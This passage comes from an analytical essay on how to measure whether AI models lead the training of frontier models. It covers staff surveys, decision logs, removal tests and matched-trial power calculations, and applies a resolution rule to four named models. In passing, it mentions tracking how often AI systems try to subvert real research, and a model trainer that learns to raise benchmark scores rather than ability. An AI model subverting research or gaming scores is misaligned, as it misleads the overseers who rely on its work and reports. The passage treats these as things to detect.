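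Two more come from staff surveys, one about productivity and one about AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Another three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how often AI-generated work contains defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. The remaining four cover the organisation's headcount, its use of computing, computing's share of its spending, and its lists of what AI may do without approval.

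Six of the measures bear most directly on the resolution rule.

| Measure | What it helps to estimate | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time by activity | Labour | Software can't record thinking done away from a screen |
| Computing used by internal agents | Labour | More efficient models need less computing for the same work |
| Computing's share of research spending | Labour | It changes with the price of chips |
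| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Decisions | Researchers may understate it to protect their reputations |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Decisions | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| AI-only, human-only and mixed teams on the same tasks | What people still add | The result depends on how skilled the people are |

Computing's share of spending is the easiest of these measures to calculate, but it may also be the easiest to misread, because it can rise when models do no more of the work than before. If a company spends $8 billion on research computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else, the share is 80%. If the price of computing then doubles and nothing else changes, the share rises to 89%.

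Chan and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in high-stakes decisions by adding a few questions to the approval process that companies already use for large training runs. Staff would record whether AI supplied the first options, analysed data, drafted the memo, raised a concern that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation they adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI's involvement was. A company would first need to define which decisions are high-stakes, which is one reason Chan and colleagues rate the measure's feasibility as only low to moderate.

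Answers that staff give on the day are better evidence than their memories months later. A full log would also include the options the agent rejected, how long the reviewer spent on the evidence, and whether the reviewer overruled the agent. If reviewers overruled an agent 20 times, the company could test each pair of options in a small experiment to see who was right. If neither side had better judgement, the reviewers' option would win 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time.

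None of the 14 measures gives models' share of the training signal, so a company would have to work that out from its data and grading records. Most of them also describe automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important change. If AI did everything except set the research direction, automating that last task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing most of the measures.

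Some of this reporting has begun. OpenAI's November report has sections on researchers' time, their views on AI, and agent use relative to labour costs, but it has no section specifically on who makes high-stakes decisions. Companies collect nearly all such data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation if they feared government intervention. Outside organisations could run the surveys to a common standard, which would also make companies easier to compare.

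### Taking the model away

A log can show that a model made a decision without showing that the decision mattered. One way to test whether it mattered is to remove the model trainer and see what the developer loses. Jason Liu applied this test informally to Luna, estimating that without Sol, OpenAI would have lost perhaps two weeks but would still have had Luna.

A proper test has to specify what researchers would use in place of the model. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security around its model Astra, and the computing it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Teams moved computing to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers who lost their best agent would probably switch to the next best one similarly. The test would then measure the difference between two agents rather than the value of having one.

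Getting people to work without any AI is becoming difficult. Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its developer trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks METR assigned them to do without AI.

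| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. An AI company running such a trial on its own staff would face the same problem. It would also face an error in the other direction, because researchers who had handed their coding to agents for a year would be out of practice, and their slow work without agents would make the model trainer look more valuable than it was.

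### Matched trials

In a matched trial, two teams start with the same base model, computing budget and deadline, and both may use the same coding agents. People make the decisions in one team, and a model makes them in the other. An assessor who doesn't know which team trained which model then tests both models on tasks that neither team has seen.

Anthropic's April experiment on weak-to-strong training is the nearest published case, but it did not compare the agents and human researchers on equal terms. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, while two researchers recovered 23% in a week. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours.

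A single run per team would also prove little, because the same method gives different results each time. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference the trial should detect. Each side then needs about

*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

runs. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If σ and δ are both 2 points, *n* is 15.7, so each side needs about 16 runs. Detecting a one-point difference would take 63.

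A standard deviation of two points is realistic for small experiments. In Rank and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation of an agent's overall PostTrainBench score over three runs ranged from 0.8 to 4.5 points. With a standard deviation of 4.5 points, detecting a two-point difference between two agents would take 80 runs of each.

The human-led runs would cost far more than the model-led ones. A complete PostTrainBench run covers 28 combinations of base model and benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, each run costs up to about $1,600 in chip rental and usage fees, so 16 runs would cost up to about $25,000. If people worked the full ten hours on each combination, the same 16 runs would take 4,480 hours, or more than two years of one researcher's time.

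A trial with only four runs per side would have less than a 30% chance of detecting a real two-point difference. If it found no significant difference, that would be poor evidence that models lead training as well as people do.

No one will train a frontier model 32 times to answer this question. With one run per side and the same variation of 2 points, the two results would have to differ by more than 5.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by only 3 points on the Intelligence Index. The 5.5-point threshold is itself a guess, because companies don't publish how much their frontier runs vary.

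Trials on smaller models could show whether a model makes better decisions than people about training models of a given size, and for which kinds of decision. If a company repeated the trials at several sizes, they could also show whether the model's advantage grows or shrinks as size increases. Suppose the model-led team wins by 3 points at 1 billion parameters, 2 points at 10 billion and 1 point at 100 billion, with 16 runs per side at each size. If the lead kept shrinking by 1 point with each tenfold increase in size, the teams would tie at 1 trillion.

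The predicted gap has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, compared with about 1.4 for each measured gap, even if the trend stays perfectly straight. Small trials also can't reveal faults that appear only in the largest runs, or test judgement on decisions that can't be retried, such as whether to abandon a frontier run that has gone wrong after two months.

### Four cases under the rule

The table applies the rule to four models or types of model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra represents students merged from specialists. "Undisclosed" means the developer has described the training without giving the figure, and "unknown" means no figure has been found.

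| Case | Over half the signal from models? | Over half the labour? | Over half the decisions? | First for 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, probably no | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes when merging the specialists, undisclosed overall | Undisclosed | No, as far as NVIDIA describes it | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown | Unclear | No, by Anthropic's account | Not yet, about four weeks |
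| A PostTrainBench model | Varies in post-training, unknown overall | Yes in post-training, probably no overall | Yes in post-training, no overall | No |

None of them satisfies the rule. OpenAI describes Luna's training data only in general terms, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the training signal came from models. Luna wouldn't satisfy the rule even with full disclosure, because OpenAI designed it to be weaker than Sol.

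The PostTrainBench model is the only one with a clearly model-led stage and is also the furthest from the frontier. An agent made nearly all the choices during its ten hours of post-training, but people had already made the important choices about the base model. How much of its training counts as model-led therefore depends heavily on whether the base model is included.

Claude Fable 5.2 comes closest to meeting the standard for "best" and could reach the 30-day mark within about a week. Its labour entry is unclear because Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured work in August but led or collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic hasn't converted either figure into the hours a person would have needed, or reported either one for Fable 5.2 alone.

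The entry for Claude's decisions depends on the wording of one estimate. Anthropic's essay puts setting direction at a single-digit percentage of the work, and people still do most of that part. The Decoder instead reported that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, which would mean that Claude's training is already model-led. A published log of decisions would remove the ambiguity.

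### Observations that would count against the claim

Several findings would make a "yes" less likely well before the end of 2028:

- **Model-led runs fall behind as scale grows.** If human-led teams win by more at each larger size, the problem probably lies in the models' judgement rather than in a few unlucky runs.
- **Labour and decisions drift apart.** If models do 90% of the work through several releases but their share of high-stakes decisions stays near 10%, handing over labour does not lead to handing over decisions.
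- **People overrule agents and are usually right.** A company would then have a good reason to keep people in charge, especially if newer agents did no better.
- **Gains disappear on new tests.** A model-led student may beat its predecessor on familiar benchmarks but not on private ones. That would suggest that the trainer had learned to raise scores rather than ability.
- **The most automated companies lose ground.** If first place keeps going to developers that leave fewer decisions to models, the competitive case for model-led training is weak.

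A single failed run would be much weaker evidence, since human-led runs fail too. If staff could have trained the same model themselves a few weeks later, that would suggest the model trainer saved time rather than made the student better, but it wouldn't refute the claim.

The rule could also resolve "no" for reasons unrelated to ability. Companies may keep people in charge because they don't trust their models, or because a law requires it. The forecast would then be wrong about what companies do, but matched trials on smaller models could still show that a model was able to lead the work.
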